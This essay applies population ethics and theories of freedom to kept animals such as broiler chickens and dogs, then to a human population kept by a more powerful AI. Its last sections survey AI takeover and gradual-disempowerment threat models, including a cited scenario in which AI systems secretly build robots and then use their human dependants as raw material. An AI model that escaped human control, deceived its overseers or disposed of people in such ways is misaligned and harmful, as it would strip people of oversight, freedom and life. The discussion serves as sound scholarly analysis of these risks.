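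Two other findings are relevant to kept animals. When participants judged a population in which happy people were as intensely happy as unhappy people were unhappy, they thought on average that about 62 per cent had to be happy for the population's existence to be good overall, although the most common answer was 51 per cent. Yet when they judged the addition of a single person, they thought adding a very happy person was about as good as adding a very unhappy one was bad, so they did not regard creating happy people as neutral. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start but thinks it needs more follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe.

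### Applying the views to meat chickens

Greaves defines these views in terms of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the relevant number of chickens is how many pass through the farms in a year, not how many are alive at once. The distinction matters when lives are short. In the earlier example of farms with room for 10 billion broilers, about 61 billion birds pass through in a year if each lives for 60 days, and about 122 billion if each lives for 30. If each day of life is worth 1 unit, each bird has a lifetime welfare of 60 in the first case and 30 in the second.

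The total view ranks the two cases equally, because each adds up to about 3,650 billion units. The average view favours the longer lives, which average 60 units each, compared with 30 for the shorter ones. With a critical level of 20 units per life, the longer lives are worth about 2,430 billion units and the shorter ones half as much, because 20 units are subtracted for each bird and there are twice as many birds with short lives.

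Real broilers may not have good lives. The table uses the earlier estimates of time in pain to give a rough value for a whole life, measured in mildly pleasant waking hours. It applies the same three sets of weights for an hour of Hurtful or Disabling pain and again leaves out Excruciating pain.

| Hurtful and Disabling hours count as | Conventional broiler | Slower-growing broiler |
|---|---|---|
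| −0.5 and −3 | +20 | +510 |
| −1 and −10 | −500 | +260 |
| −2 and −30 | −1,800 | −330 |

With the middle weights, 76 billion conventional broilers a year add up to about −38 trillion hours on the total view, and the large population makes the result worse. With the mildest weights, a conventional broiler's life has a small positive value, but about five more hours of Disabling pain per bird would cancel it. The breeding hens' hunger alone subtracts nearly 60 hours per broiler at those weights, so conventional production probably comes out negative on the total view in every row.

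Slower-growing birds live for 56 days instead of 42, so farmers would raise about 57 billion a year instead of 76 billion if the number alive at any time stayed the same. If we compare only these two flocks, the smaller, slower-growing one is better in every row on the total and average views, on any critical-level view with a threshold of zero or more, and on the variable-value views described above. With the middle weights, for example, the total rises from −38 trillion to about +15 trillion. The case for fewer birds with better lives therefore does not depend on which of these theories is right.

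There are two exceptions. On the average view, if most other animals had lives far worse than a broiler's, adding even miserable broilers would raise the average, so having more of them could be better. On a strict person-affecting view, switching breeds benefits no bird, because the slower-growing birds are different individuals. But all of these views count better lives for existing birds as an improvement, provided the number of birds stays the same and nobody else is worse off. Ways to improve those lives include treating injuries and stunning birds more effectively at slaughter.

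The theories conflict on whether to breed additional slower-growing broilers if their lives are worth living. The total view implies that more would be better, other things being equal. John and Sebo report that some philosophers regard this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by their outcomes, because it could permit or even require farming more animals. A critical-level view implies that more would be better only if the birds' welfare is above the threshold, and the average view only if it is above the average.

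None of these theories implies that farmers now raise the right number of birds. In *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) combine economic models of farming with ethical criteria based on both the number of animals and their welfare. They find that even when raising animals for food is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many of them. This is probably because farmers pay for extra space and care but buyers rarely pay more for an animal's comfort, so raising more animals in worse conditions is usually cheaper.

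## Judging freedom and self-government as parts of a good life

Theories of population ethics combine the welfare of individuals but do not specify what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience counts, a keeper could give a population excellent lives by supplying food, medicine and company, without letting its members decide anything. Many people would think these lives lacked something important, at least if the population were human.

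### Sen's objection to reproductive success

In a 1992 essay in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen accepts Darwin's explanation of how evolution works and objects only to treating its results as a measure of progress. Darwin judged progress by the excellence of the species that evolution produced, and many later Darwinians judged excellence by reproductive success, the ability to outnumber and outlive rivals. Sen would instead judge progress by the quality of the lives individuals can lead.

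Sen argues partly that reproductive success may not rank types consistently, because one type can outcompete another in one environment and lose to it elsewhere. A broiler line, for example, does well in a heated shed but would die out in a forest. His main objection is that a trait can help a lineage multiply without making any life better. Male primates that fight over females have much larger canine teeth than monogamous males, but the monogamous males have no obvious reason to envy them. Pain helps animals survive by warning them of injury, but people do not conclude that pain is good to have.

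Sen then imagines that tyrants keep a variety of human beings as vassals in inhuman conditions. Over many generations, the vassals evolve into useful slaves who are hard to kill and reproduce very quickly. By the standard of reproductive success they have made progress, which Sen thinks is absurd. He adds that people impose exactly this kind of arrangement on the animals they eat. The comparison fits breeding animals best, since most broilers die before they can reproduce.

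Sen argues that people can use their values to judge natural selection even if those values are products of it, because an ability can serve purposes other than the one it evolved for. Colour vision may have helped our ancestors find prey, but people can also use it to enjoy a painting by Cézanne.

The case of the vassals is a strong objection to measuring progress by the number of descendants, but it does not show that freedom matters in itself. Anyone who cares about suffering would already condemn the vassals' inhuman conditions. To test the value of freedom, we have to suppose that the tyrants now give the vassals good food, medical care and pleasant company, but still decide where they live, what work they do and who has children with whom.

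### Pleasure, desire and capability

If a good life consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the comfortable vassals live well. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, tests this account with the film *The Truman Show*. Truman Burbank enjoys his life, but his wife and friends are actors and a television company secretly controls everything that happens to him. Most people think Truman would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. A defender of the pleasure account could reply that people think this because they expect the deception to fail and worry about his future distress.

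A second account measures a life by how far it satisfies the person's desires. Cochrane imagines a slave who grows up believing that her life is worth less than her master's and wants above all to serve him. She gets what she wants, yet most people think freedom would be in her interest. Some philosophers therefore count only desires that a person has formed freely. Cochrane thinks they concede his point, because they have made freedom part of the definition of a good life. But one could instead count only desires that a person would keep if she had accurate information, and the slave might stop wanting to serve if she learned that she was her master's equal.

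Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum assess lives by capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could eat more. Capabilities depend on people's circumstances as well as their characteristics, so a healthy, talented vassal can still lack many of them. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, planning one's own life, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. She does not think a large amount of one can make up for the absence of another.

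The table applies the three accounts to different versions of Sen's case.

| Vassals | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| In inhuman conditions | Bad | Probably bad | Bad |
| Comfortable, but wanting to leave | Good if their distress is mild | Mixed, since a major desire is frustrated | Good health and company, little control |
| Comfortable and wanting to stay | Good | Good | Good health and company, little control |

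The capabilities account is the only one on which it makes no difference that the vassals have lost the wish to leave. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which capabilities matter, and the contented vassals may disagree. Nussbaum acknowledges that feminists who question women's satisfaction with their position are often accused of being totalitarian. The accusation is weaker against a demand for opportunities, because opening the gates would not force any vassal to leave.

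### Wants that shrink to fit

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want less because they can get less. Suppose a prisoner wants ten things and gets four of them, so that 40 per cent of his desires are satisfied. If he stops wanting five of the things he lacks, he gets four of the five things he still wants, and the figure rises to 80 per cent even though the prison has not changed.

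Nussbaum rejects preferences as the basis for political principles because habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can distort even people's wishes for their own lives. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, explains that Sen's argument about adaptive preferences differs from that of the social theorist Jon Elster, partly because Sen emphasises the need of "underdogs" to survive. A servant who learns to enjoy small comforts may cope better than one who keeps hoping for a different life. The servant's contentment can be real, but it is poor evidence that the servant's conditions are good.

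Some adaptation is harmless. A 40-year-old who no longer hopes to become a professional footballer has adjusted sensibly to the facts. The servant's case is different because other people created the limits and could remove them.

Breeding can produce the same result without any individual giving up a desire. Suppose half the birds in a flock struggle against confinement and the farmer breeds only from the other half. If the difference is partly inherited, a smaller share of the next generation will struggle, even though each bird keeps the same temperament all its life.

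In CORDIS's *Could we breed animals that don't mind being eaten?*, the neuroscientist Tom Smulders says that domesticated animals are less afraid of people than their wild relatives and have a weaker stress response. He argues that if welfare depends on subjective experience, breeders should at least try to produce an animal that "doesn't mind being eaten". Some companies now breed broilers for healthier legs, which reduces the birds' pain and helps them walk, whereas breeding them not to mind being lame would not help them walk. Both changes might be equally good on the pleasure account, but on the capabilities account only healthier legs improve what the bird can do.

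Sen makes a related criticism of Darwinian ideas of progress, which he thinks encourage people to adapt the species instead of improving the world it lives in. Farmers could likewise use hens' contentment as an excuse to keep bad cages. But more space isn't automatically better for hens that already exist. Smulders points out that farmers have not bred hens to cope with large environments, and that badly designed cage-free housing can be very stressful for them.

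Breeding has so far removed few of wild chickens' desires. *Why Do Hens Pile?* reports that domestication has mainly changed the frequency of chickens' behaviours without eliminating them. *A cognitive approach to better understand foraging strategies* reports that domestic fowl can spend up to 60 per cent of their time foraging. The contented farm animal is therefore still largely hypothetical, and a hen in a bare cage probably has many frustrated desires.

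Dogs may have inherited a tendency to defer to people. Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested this in *Deference or sociability?* (2026). A familiar trainer competed with each of 11 dogs and 12 wolves for food on a board with a rope at each end, protesting loudly and pulling against the animal for three seconds. The dogs pulled less vigorously than the wolves, as deferring animals would, but they also approached the food faster. Since the researchers had trained the animals to pull the rope, the dogs may have been torn between doing the task and obeying the trainer.

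It is harder to say whether breeding for contentment would wrong an animal. *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals* (Wilcox, 2022) argues that changing an animal's desires through brain surgery can harm it even if it never feels worse, because the surgery bypasses the way animals normally form desires, through experiences that depend partly on their own choices. This argument does not easily apply to breeding, because a newly hatched chick has no earlier desires for the breeder to override. Hadley adds that animals engineered to suffer less would still have some preferences unless they were completely unconscious, and that people could have moral obligations to respect those preferences.

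### Why a kind master still dominates

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an objection to the comfortable arrangement that does not depend on what the vassals feel or want. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes his definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains that power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without having to justify it or consider the interests of those subject to it.

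In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where having a master made a person unfree even if the master was kind. Suppose a master has never stopped his slave from going to market. She can still go only as long as he allows it, and if he changes his mind she has nobody to appeal to. His kindness restrains him, but it is part of his own will, so it can't protect her from that will. For Pettit, she would be free only if something outside the master's control, such as a law she could enforce, took away his power to stop her.

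Power can also change how people behave even when it isn't used. Swan's *Three Concepts of Political Liberty* mentions flattery, raised caps and an inability to look the master in the eye. A slave who flatters her master may suffer less interference, but she flatters him because he could interfere. IEET's *Freedom* describes a similar point that Pettit makes about desires. If being free only meant that nobody frustrated your desires, a prisoner could become free by learning to want whatever the warden wanted.

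Pettit's definition of domination may cover too much. A stranger in a dark street has the capacity to rob a passer-by, but it seems odd to say that every strong stranger dominates everyone weaker. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the definition must either include such cases, making domination almost universal, or exclude them in a way that turns it back into a theory of actual interference. The master's position differs at least in degree, since his power is lasting and the slave can't avoid him.

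Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. This seems plausible for real slaves, because laws and patrols usually stopped them from leaving even if their own master was gentle. If Goldwater is right, people can condemn slavery under a kind master without Pettit's theory.

Having a kind master is bad for a slave partly because the master might turn cruel. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within 30 years is about 26 per cent. An account based on pleasure can include this risk and any anxiety it causes. But Pettit would consider the slave unfree even if the master were certain to stay kind.

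### Trading independence for security

A person could agree that the tyrants dominate the comfortable vassals and still prefer the vassals' life to a free but dangerous one. Most junglefowl chicks die young, and free people can also starve or die in wars. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, accepts that freedom sometimes has to give way to happiness or a sense of security. He also notes that each increase in freedom does not always add the same value. A second job option may matter a great deal to someone who has only one, while an eleventh may matter very little.

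Most people would probably accept a master if the only alternative were starvation, and it would be hard to call them foolish. This shows only that food can be worth more than independence. A fair comparison should also include arrangements that offer security without a master. For example, the tyrants could feed the vassals and treat their diseases without controlling whom they marry.

Security under a keeper may also last only as long as the keeper needs the population, as happened with American working horses.

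Consent also matters. Cochrane allows that people may choose lives in which others make many of their decisions. A monk who enters a monastery as an adult and can leave has chosen to give up some freedom, but a child born there and locked inside never made that choice. The comfortable vassals are like the child, even if none of them would leave given the chance.

Sen argues that freedom is not a "luxury" for the poor, according to *Ethics of choice, freedom and utility*, a Times Higher Education review of his work. He was writing about coercive measures to reduce birth rates, under which officials are more likely to treat poorer people brutally. Freedom can therefore matter most to the poor, because they have few other ways to resist mistreatment.

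### Whether animals have an interest in freedom

Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in freedom itself, only in what it brings them. He thinks freedom is good in itself for most adult humans because they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. This requires reflecting on one's desires, and he sees no evidence that most species can do so. Great apes, whales and dolphins are possible exceptions, so as a precaution he would ban keeping and using them.

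Cochrane compares a pet dog whose owner loves him with a slave whose master treats her well. The dog can pursue his desires for food, exercise and company while living under his owner's control. The slave may be just as comfortable, but she can't choose and lead her own life. For the same reason, Cochrane thinks that breeding and training a horse for show-jumping need not harm it, while breeding and training a human to be a gymnast would harm that person.

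Cochrane still condemns much of what farmers do. A caged hen has a strong interest in getting out because the cage makes her suffer, and elephants and polar bears need a lot of space to avoid frustration. But he would reform the keeping of animals rather than abolish all of it. He also rejects the argument that animals need freedom in order to behave naturally. A stag that fights its rivals may be a better specimen, but a painful wound does not make its life better for the stag itself.

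Schmidt replies that even if freedom matters to animals only as a means to other benefits, people can't skip it and supply those benefits directly. Animals can't tell us what they want, individuals of the same species want different things, and their wants change with age. So giving them more options is often the best way to meet needs their keepers don't know about. He gives the example of Tommy, a dog in Santiago de Chile who had a family to feed him but spent his days as he liked, barking at cars and visiting the neighbours.

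Having control can also affect an animal's welfare directly. In an experiment that Schmidt describes, Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one group could end them, by pressing a panel. The dogs with control recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of helplessness. In CU Boulder's *Making a political turn in the fight for animal rights* (2026), the researcher Dayton Martindale cites the example of giant pandas, which were less stressed when they could move between their exhibit and a private enclosure, even if they mostly stayed in the exhibit.

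Martindale also cites contrafreeloading, in which an animal works for food although the same food is freely available. He says animals, including dogs, often ignore a free bowl and choose the task. The evidence for dogs is weaker than this suggests. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, offered 38 pet dogs half of each of ten meals on a tray and half hidden in a fabric mat. The dogs were willing to search the mat while food remained on the tray, but did not prefer it. The study also cites evidence that laying hens work for food less readily than junglefowl, possibly because food is less certain in the wild.

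An animal that works for food may be trying to learn where to find more, or it may enjoy the activity. It could have either motive without wanting to be free of its keeper. The experiments support giving animals choices and things to do, but a good owner could provide both.

Wilcox (2021) argues in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals* that freedom is good for animals even when it brings no other benefit. He imagines Florence, a horse whose ranger plans every minute of her life. All the desires that matter to her welfare are satisfied, but she never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks this harms her because she is an agent and should have some say in her own life. Left to herself, she would also have formed more specific desires, such as swimming in one particular lake or spending time with one horse and not another.

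Florence's case is hard to judge because a real horse in her position would probably be frustrated, and readers may be reacting to that frustration. Schmidt's argument is a safer guide in practice because it requires only that keepers are often wrong about what animals want.

On most of these views, the verdict can differ for a dog and a person. A dog with a caring owner, plenty of exercise and some choice about where to go may lack nothing that matters to him, whereas a person in the same position would have no chance to plan their life and would usually be aware of this.

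Domination is less clearly a problem for dogs. Schmidt doubts that animals have reason to care about a power nobody uses. But Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, want to free animals from human domination without ending their relationships with people. Other people can take an owner to court on a dog's behalf. Since 2007, the Animal Welfare Act has required owners in England and Wales to meet their animals' needs. Such laws put an outside check on the owner, as Pettit's theory requires, and they protect the dog whether or not domination itself is bad for it.

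Cochrane's distinction depends on mental abilities, not species, so it also applies to human infants. He accepts this and points out that adults rightly control much of what babies do. The harder case is a keeper who breeds people until their descendants cannot reflect on their desires. Cochrane's account implies that lack of freedom does not in itself harm these descendants, though most of us would think something terrible had happened.

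### Whether a people or a species can flourish

One explanation is that humanity as a whole suffers the loss. A species or a people could then flourish or decline in a way that is not the sum of how well its members' lives go.

Groups have properties that no member has. A breed of cattle can have little genetic variety, and a people can have its own language or govern itself. If a foreign ruler takes over a country and leaves everyone's private life as comfortable as before, the people have still lost their self-government, which none of them could have had alone. But a property of a group is not necessarily good for the group. The density of a forest, for example, belongs to no single tree, but it doesn't follow that density benefits the forest.

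Showing that a people has a good of its own would require an example of something that benefits the people without benefiting any past, present or future member. Self-government is not a clear example, because it helps protect each citizen from domination. Preserving a language is not a clear example either, because its loss matters to speakers who wanted to pass it on, and perhaps to grandchildren who can't read the family's letters.

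"Not the sum" could also refer to how welfare is distributed within a people. Suppose one people has a million members with a welfare of 5 each, while another has half a million with 10 and half a million with 0. The totals are equal, but many would say the first people is doing better. This judgement still depends entirely on how individual members live.

Some writers think looking only at individuals misses too much. *In Pursuit of Animal Justice* describes the philosopher Matthew Calarco's complaint that a focus on the welfare of individual animals makes environmental concerns secondary. Sen thinks people can explain an endangered species' value by what they have reason to care about, including the variety of life around them. On his view, a species can be worth saving even if it has no welfare of its own.

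Letting the good of a group outweigh the lives of its members is also dangerous. Sen connects judging progress by the quality of the species with eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by limiting who had children, in some cases through forced sterilisation. The tyrants in his example could similarly point out that the vassals had become hardier and more fertile with every generation.

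Chickens have less to lose as a group than people do, since a flock has no laws or shared plans. But junglefowl hens raise their chicks, while broilers hatch in incubators and never meet their mothers. If losing family life is bad for chickens, that is probably because hens and chicks would live better together.

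## Applying the tests to a human population kept by a more powerful AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, warned in *Life* magazine that if computers ever got control, people might never regain it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Pets are numerous and many live well, so the tests applied to dogs and chickens can also be applied to people kept this way.

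Darrach (1970), who interviewed Minsky for the magazine, worried mainly about dependence. Power grids, airlines and food distribution already relied on computers, and he reported that experts expected governments to hand over economic and military decisions as well. Minsky thought switching off a computer that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He and his colleague Seymour Papert believed people would have to work out how to control computers before putting them in charge of anything society needed to survive.

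Minsky's line about pets described what might happen if they failed, and he may have meant it partly as a joke. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* that a former associate of Minsky's advised him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky repeated it three times.

### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

Many people who worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task, hope to make it care about human welfare. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would not be enough, based on Pettit's view that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. People living under a friendly superintelligence would be in the slave's position, since only the AI's own wishes would protect them. They would also have reason to keep it pleased, much as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

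One objection is that Pettit does not regard every powerful agent as a master. A government can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if it has to follow their interests and they can challenge its decisions. An AI might resemble such a government by asking people what they want, listening to their debates and carrying out whatever they decide.

Sparrow replies that Pettit requires a government to do more than listen. Citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI.

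Even if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to act against human interests, Sparrow thinks people would still be unfree as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that they would be free if the AI were unable to act against them, perhaps because its design made it impossible for it to want to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with them would be genuinely intelligent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI were mistaken about what was good for people.

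The difference between an AI that never wants to harm people and one that can't want to is very small, and Sparrow admits that the case is hard to fit with ordinary ideas of freedom. Whether people can correct the AI probably matters more. If engineers permanently fixed its understanding of human interests, the AI would stay bound by their opinions long after they died, and their great-grandchildren might disagree with those opinions but have no way to change them. If the great-grandchildren could reliably correct the AI or switch it off, they would not be its pets. The objection therefore works best for an AI that people still control.

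Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He does not rule out that people should sometimes agree to become an AI's pets. Someone who thinks freedom is one good among several might accept this if it ended war and most disease.

### When a surviving population still counts as a catastrophe

Researchers who study threats to humanity's future consider more than survival. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks to include the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. He compared these risks to the worst things that can happen to a person or a people. He put life imprisonment in the same category as death because the prisoner can no longer live the kind of life he hoped for, and he also included the permanent enslavement of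 a people.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) classifies existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A huge population kept in misery belongs in the last group.

A human population kept in comfort is harder to classify. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* quotes a passage from the same book in which Ord writes that an AI could take control without causing extinction, and that this "could easily be an existential catastrophe nonetheless". But he adds that with luck the outcome might be good or at least decent. He seems to regard the loss of control as a catastrophe mainly because of its likely consequences.

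The verdict also depends on how one defines a loss. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether "existential catastrophe" should refer to a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. Suppose that humanity, left to itself, has an equal chance of a future worth 100 and a future worth 0, which gives an expected value of 50. An AI then takes control and guarantees everyone a comfortable future worth 60. The expected value has risen by 10, so there has been no catastrophe by the first definition, but there may have been one by the second because the future worth 100 is no longer possible.

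Another difficulty is deciding who counts as humanity. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. If the AIs were moral agents and did well, a world of thriving AIs and kept humans might therefore fulfil "humanity's" potential. This is a little like counting a farmer's prosperity as part of his hens' success, although humans, unlike hens, would have created their keepers.

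Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid some of these problems by assessing separately whether humans survive, whether civilisation can still function or rebuild, and whether people have meaningful influence over its direction. Humans could survive and prosper after permanently losing that influence. A disaster could also kill most people and leave the survivors with a good chance of recovery. If 100 million free people survived and their number grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 440 years.

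Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Letting machines make decisions does not meet this standard if people can still change the arrangement, and neither does a long interruption of human control. The standard sensibly separates dependence from disaster, but a kept population would find it hard to apply because it could rarely be sure that its keeper would never weaken or break down.

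### How people could lose control without a takeover

Minsky imagined computers taking control, and Sparrow imagined a single superintelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need people in order to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A government also needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it would harm itself by treating all of them badly.

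If AI could do people's work more cheaply, companies that kept employing people would lose business to those that switched to AI. States that insisted on human officials and soldiers could fall behind their rivals. Each step might be reasonable for whoever took it, but together they would remove much of the reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

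Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay rich but lose influence, or absolute, where people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people now control 95 per cent of all spending and AI systems the other 5 per cent. If human spending grows by 2 per cent a year and AI spending by 10 per cent, people will spend about seven times as much after a century, but their share of the total will have fallen to about 1 per cent.

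People in this position might not feel that anything had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues still call it an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards goals it had chosen. They compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever, but whose cultures have little influence within the states that surround them.

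In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues liken the people to "cattle in an industrial farm", which depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence. But farmers feed cattle because they want beef and milk, whereas the economy in this scenario no longer needs anything that people produce. In that respect, the people would be more like American working horses after farmers bought tractors.

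The obvious remedies could make people more dependent. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, human oversight of important decisions and faster democratic procedures, but they do not think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the problem.

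*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for leaving their social mechanisms underdeveloped. These mechanisms matter because usefulness is not the only source of influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger voters care about their parents. But retired people live in countries that still need workers, so their position doesn't show that a whole population could keep its influence after its work lost its value.

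*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how individuals give up control to AI now, using conversations between people and AI assistants, and points out that deferring to an assistant is not always harmful. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, people could start to lose control even though a person is still involved in every task. This would be an early step towards the much more permanent loss of control across whole institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

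### Four human populations compared

The tests for animals can be applied to four imaginary human populations. The first two have 100 billion members each, as in the earlier example of a kept population, and an AI controls their food, movement and breeding. The first lives in misery and the second in comfort. The third is a protected reserve of a billion people, who make their own laws and grow their own food on land the AI leaves to them. The fourth has 100 million members and no stronger party above it. Its members live slightly less well than those in the reserve because they don't have the AI's medicines. All the welfare figures are invented.

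| Test | Many kept in misery | Many kept in comfort | Self-governing reserve | Small free population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Control of reproduction | The keeper | The keeper | The people, as far as the land allows | The people |
| Persistence without the keeper | Most would die | Most would die | Likely | Has no keeper |
| Welfare of each person | −2 | +6 | +8 | +7 |
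| Total value | −200 billion | +600 billion | +8 billion | +0.7 billion |
| Average value | −2 | +6 | +8 | +7 |
| Freedom | None | Little, even if the keeper is kind | Self-government that the keeper could end | Self-government and no master |

Every test except population size ranks the miserable population last or tied for last. Its members are in much the same position as the vassals in Sen's example. No theory of welfare or population ethics in the table gives a reason to prefer their world to any of the others.

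The two kept populations also do equally badly on persistence, because comfort does not make people less dependent. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines an AI that runs everything people need and then turns itself off without warning. He supposes that 95 per cent of people would die within months, and that the survivors would have no seeds, tools or knowledge of farming. The world supported about a billion people without electricity in 1800, but most of them lived by farming. A population of 100 billion that had never needed to learn to farm could easily end up smaller than the reserve.

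Control of reproduction could weaken the kept populations in another way. If the keeper bred each generation from only 1,000 fathers, the formula used for cattle would give a population of 100 billion an effective size of about 4,000. The keeper could also choose parents for their contentment, and the figure of +6 would then partly reflect that people had been bred to want little.

The theories' rankings differ most for the comfortable population. On the total view, it is by far the best of the four. Critical-level views also rank it first, unless a life has to be worth almost 6 before it improves the world. Variable-value views like the one described earlier do the same, unless additional people add little value once there are a few hundred million. The average view ranks the reserve first and the comfortable population third.

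Counting freedom as part of welfare makes little difference to the total view. The reserve would have the larger total only if the lack of freedom reduced each comfortable person's welfare from 6 to below 0.08. Someone who prefers the reserve therefore has to reject the total view or hold that no number of extra people can make up for the loss of freedom.

The choice between the reserve and the small free population depends on whether one accepts Pettit's theory. The reserve does better on numbers, total value and average value, and its people already run their own affairs. By Sparrow's argument they are still unfree, since they govern themselves only for as long as the AI lets them. The AI might also stop letting them. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in an 1868 treaty, but took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. If the risk of something similar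 were high enough, the reserve's expected welfare could fall below that of the free population, and even someone who cared only about welfare could prefer the free population.

It also matters how a kept population came about. Suppose an AI took control of today's 8 billion people and then bred another 92 billion. The people already alive might have lost their freedom, and on a strict person-affecting view, the happy lives added later would do nothing to make up for that loss. The later people, like Podgorski's pigs, could complain about how the keeper treated them but not about being created.

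Population size is also a poor guide to which cases meet the definitions of existential catastrophe. One of the largest populations in the table is the clearest catastrophe, and the smallest may have lost none of its potential. The reserve is a borderline case because its people control their own society but not the wider civilisation around them. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, they would probably count as disempowered if the arrangement were permanent. Ord's category of dystopia fits the reserve poorly because its people live well.

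### Whether an AI would keep many people

A kept population can be large only if its keeper has a reason to keep it large. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss this in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the horses that survived the arrival of the car did so because they were still useful or because people were fond of them. Humans would likewise survive only if they were useful to the AI or it cared about them.

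Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could always put the matter and energy that people consume to better use. They add that horses would have declined even further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. On this view, demand for people falls to zero as technology improves, and an AI built in a hurry is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

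Yudkowsky and Soares describe the decline of horses as a massive upsurge in death, and say that a similar fall in human numbers would be the worst event in history. An 80 per cent fall would leave about 1.6 billion people. But a human population could also shrink through fewer births, as American horse herds partly did. If people lived to 80 and their ages were evenly spread, a halt to births would cut their number by 80 per cent in 64 years without anyone dying early. A keeper that lost interest in people would not have to kill them, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it would do so.

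Stock, by contrast, thinks people are useful to AI. He argues that they are cheap and already work hard to give AI what it would want, by building data centres and power stations and mining rare earths. He also thinks AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet, so it would have little reason to compete with people for land. Stock does not expect AI to wipe out humanity, and he tells his story of the switch-off partly to show how many odd assumptions such an ending requires.

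His argument assumes that AI will go on needing human labour. In the switch-off story, however, people spend a century building robots and training them to do everything humans do, after which the AI loses nothing by getting rid of its servants. In a similar scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems that run companies win a war, and the surviving humans lead pleasant, entertaining lives under their control. Meanwhile the systems secretly build enough robots to run the economy, and once they no longer need the humans, they use them as raw material. Neither story is a forecast, but both illustrate that living comfortably does not protect people if their comfort depends on work that a machine could take over.

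Other writers expect people to survive because keeping them would take so few resources. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists a "zookeeper" outcome, in which a conscious artificial superintelligence keeps some people alive and cares for them to a degree. It argues that keeping humans well would use almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources. It reasons that a superintelligence is unlikely to see people as a threat to its resources, since even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation. It also considers slavery an inefficient way to obtain labour, which counts against Stock's picture of people as valued servants.

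The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people their sunlight. But this matters only if the AI cares at least a little about keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the figure and still reply that an AI with no concern for people would not give up even this much. The AI would also have to give up a larger share of its resources early on, before it could use resources beyond the Earth, and this is when Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the competition for land and energy.

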